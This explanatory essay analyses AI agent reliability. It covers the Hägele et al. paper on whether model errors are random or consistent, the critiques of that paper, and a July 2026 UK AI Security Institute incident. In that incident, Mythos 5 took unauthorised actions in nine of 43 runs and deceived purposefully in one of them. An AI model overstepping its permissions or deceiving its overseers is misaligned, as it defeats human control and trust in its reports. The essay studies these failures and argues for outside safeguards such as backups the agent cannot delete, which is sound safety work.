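A kitchen scale that always reads 3 grams too high has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. A scale that is equally likely to read 3 grams too high or 3 grams too low has no bias and a variance of 9, so its mean squared error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

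They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, using science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. For most tests they collected at least 30 answers to each question. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent, although about as accurate, so the pattern wasn't only because hard questions take longer.

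The results for larger models were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another test, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the best solution. The larger of these models learned to aim at the right target faster than they learned to move towards it steadily.

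Averaging several answers reduced variance without affecting bias, as the mathematics predicts. But an agent can't average over actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, so Hägele and colleagues argue that random errors tend to accumulate over a long series of real actions. They also argue that it takes hard work to make a language model pursue any goal consistently, and that developers shouldn't expect this to be easier than giving it the right goal. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

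### What the critics say

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with danger. A model that almost never fails can still score as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, and such a model might still be able to carry out a harmful plan. RobertM also points out that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can pursue long tasks.

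*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* challenges the main finding on the grounds that, for many questions, a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the questions themselves, whichever model was answering them. A comment under *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that systems too inconsistent to take over the world would also struggle to compete with more consistent systems, which the market would therefore favour.

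In a reply to RobertM, the researchers conceded that some of their claims about alignment were overstated and that "coherence" was a confusing word. They revised their summary but defended the paper. They argued that companies are reducing total error without choosing which kind remains, and that the paper is about the nature of the errors that remain. They also noted that a model that secretly and consistently pursued its own aim would show up as bias.

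The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute suggests that this last defence is too simple. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. If each of those runs scores 1 and the rest score 0, then under the formula 79% of the error is variance, because the model behaved acceptably in most runs. Yet its deception in the worst run was clearly purposeful, so behaviour can vary between runs and still follow a consistent aim within a single run. The reply acknowledges that consistency within a run is a separate matter, which the paper didn't study.

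The paper is therefore fairly good evidence that models' errors become less predictable on long tasks, but weak evidence that advanced AI won't pursue a wrong goal. Its distinction between random and consistent errors is still useful for judging accidents. Random errors by separate agents mostly happen at different times, so people can repair them one by one, while a consistent error can affect every copy at once, as in the example of the 1,000 towns. If most errors are random, a catastrophe is more likely to come from a single decision with enormous consequences, such as a response to a false nuclear alarm, than from thousands of agents failing together.

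### Whether people will keep unreliable agents away from vital systems

The best reason for optimism is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which implies that organisations won't give vital work to agents that fail at minor tasks, and that this limits the harm unreliable agents can do. Amazon's new review requirement supports this, since even a small outage led the company to introduce it. But the argument holds only if people know how unreliable an agent is, decide deliberately what it may control and can wait.

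Even organisations with a lot to lose can find it hard to wait. In November 2026, several large American banks and an internal network at the US National Security Agency had outages. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to botched patches for software flaws. AI was finding flaws faster than staff could safely fix them. Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said staff didn't always have time to test every update, because attackers could exploit the flaws in the meantime.

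Steinhauer thinks this is a temporary drawback worth accepting, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. He may be right, but the outages show that careful organisations will skip tests when delay seems more dangerous than a mistake. An army that expects its enemy to use faster AI would face the same choice with much more at stake.

People also stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Wang and colleagues cite a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of his 37-minute fatal trip. A more reliable agent can therefore be more dangerous if its users check it less. If an agent makes errors on 10% of its tasks, and its users check everything and catch 99% of them, uncaught errors affect 0.1% of tasks. If a better agent makes errors on only 1% of tasks, but its users have relaxed and catch half of them, uncaught errors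 affect 0.5% of tasks, five times as many.

Rare failures are hard to discover before an agent is deployed. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs. A company that tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, but if the company then uses the agent 10,000 times a day, it should expect about one disaster a day. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, it would need about 3 million test runs without a disaster. The Princeton group kept safety out of its overall measure of reliability because an average score hides rare failures. Some safety tests also don't check whether an agent would cause an accident unprompted. Kumar and colleagues examined a widely used set of 1,054 test cases for agents and found that every one involved an attacker.

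Finally, an agent can end up in charge of a vital system without anyone deciding to put it there. An engineer can give it broad access for a small repair, and other services can come to depend on software that it maintains. The self-limiting argument is therefore strongest for systems that people already treat as dangerous, such as nuclear weapons and reactors, and weaker for the ordinary software that connects hospitals, banks and power companies, where an agent's access can grow gradually.

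Safeguards outside the agent offer better protection than its users' caution. These include backups that the agent can't delete, updates that reach a few sites before the rest, and different models for systems that must not fail together. None of these requires a reliable agent or an alert supervisor. A simple automatic limit on outgoing orders would have stopped Knight's software within seconds, even if nobody had read the emails.
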